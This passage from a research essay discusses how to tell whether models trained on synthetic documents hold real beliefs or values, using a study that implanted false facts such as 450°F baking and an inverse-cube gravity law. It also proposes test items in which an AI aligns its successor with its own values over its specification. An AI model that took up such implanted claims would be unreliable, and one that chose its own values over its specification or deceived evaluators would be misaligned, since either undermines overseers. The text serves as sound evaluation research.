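Developers can't easily write documents about a value without naming it, but they can vary the words they use. They could train one copy of a model on documents that say "repair" and another on the same documents with "fix", then give both copies items in each vocabulary. A preference caused by word overlap would be stronger on items that use the copy's training vocabulary, while a stance would show up equally in both sets of items. This method requires an extra training run, but it works even when the options are hard to match for word overlap.

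### Testing how deeply a model believes something

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem with facts in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that present a false claim as true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that repeats "450°F" may only have learned the phrase, so they tested whether the model uses the claim elsewhere, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity for the claim resembles that for true statements.

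The first of these tests is the most useful for word effects. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. None of these tasks requires the model to state the baking temperature as an answer. Across 24 false claims, models trained on documents usually reasoned as if the claim were true, except for the most absurd claims.

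A system prompt asserting the claim had a similar effect, but models given one often gave up the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, both when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and when another model argued against them over four turns. The exceptions were again claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Researchers would have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model believed the law, depending on which kind of question they asked.

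For repair, researchers could ask indirectly by requesting a household budget or a packing list for moving house, then checking whether the model sets money aside for mending things or packs a broken lamp. But Slocum and colleagues based their training documents on long descriptions that spell out possible consequences of each claim, so some of the indirect answers may have been in the training text. Researchers need to search the documents for the consequences they test as well as for the words. A value also doesn't have the same kind of factual consequences as a claim, so a model could sincerely favor repair and still leave it out of a budget.

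Another reason to mix ordinary text into the training is that the model can otherwise bring up the implanted claim too often when asked about unrelated things. Slocum and colleagues saw this, so they put a marker before each synthetic document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Scoring one model on both kinds of option

The most direct test would give one model the same choices twice, once with options whose vocabulary isn't matched and once with options that share vocabulary. None of these six studies appears to report such a comparison. The closest is the revision of ConstitutionEval, which removed obvious cues, but Minder and colleagues don't say how much harder the items became.

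The models from Tice and colleagues would suit this comparison, because the researchers released them together with the documents and questions. The item about the successor could become:

- Align the successor with the official specification rather than with your own values
- Align the successor with your own values rather than with the official specification

The new version leaves out the deception of the evaluators, which would need its own item. A few hundred rewritten items would be enough for a first estimate, provided each also appears in its original form and in both display orders.

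The two models to compare are those that read aligned and misaligned documents in the final stage. On the original article questions, their log-odds of the aligned option differ by 5.7. Suppose that on the matched items the first model picks the aligned option 90% of the time and the second 60%. Their log-odds then differ by

ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.79

or about a third of the original difference. The remaining two thirds would depend on something that the rewriting removed, such as the familiar wording or the deception.

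Misreading could also shrink the difference, so both models should answer the comprehension question for matched items as well. Testing rewordings that keep the original vocabulary differences would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar phrasing alone.
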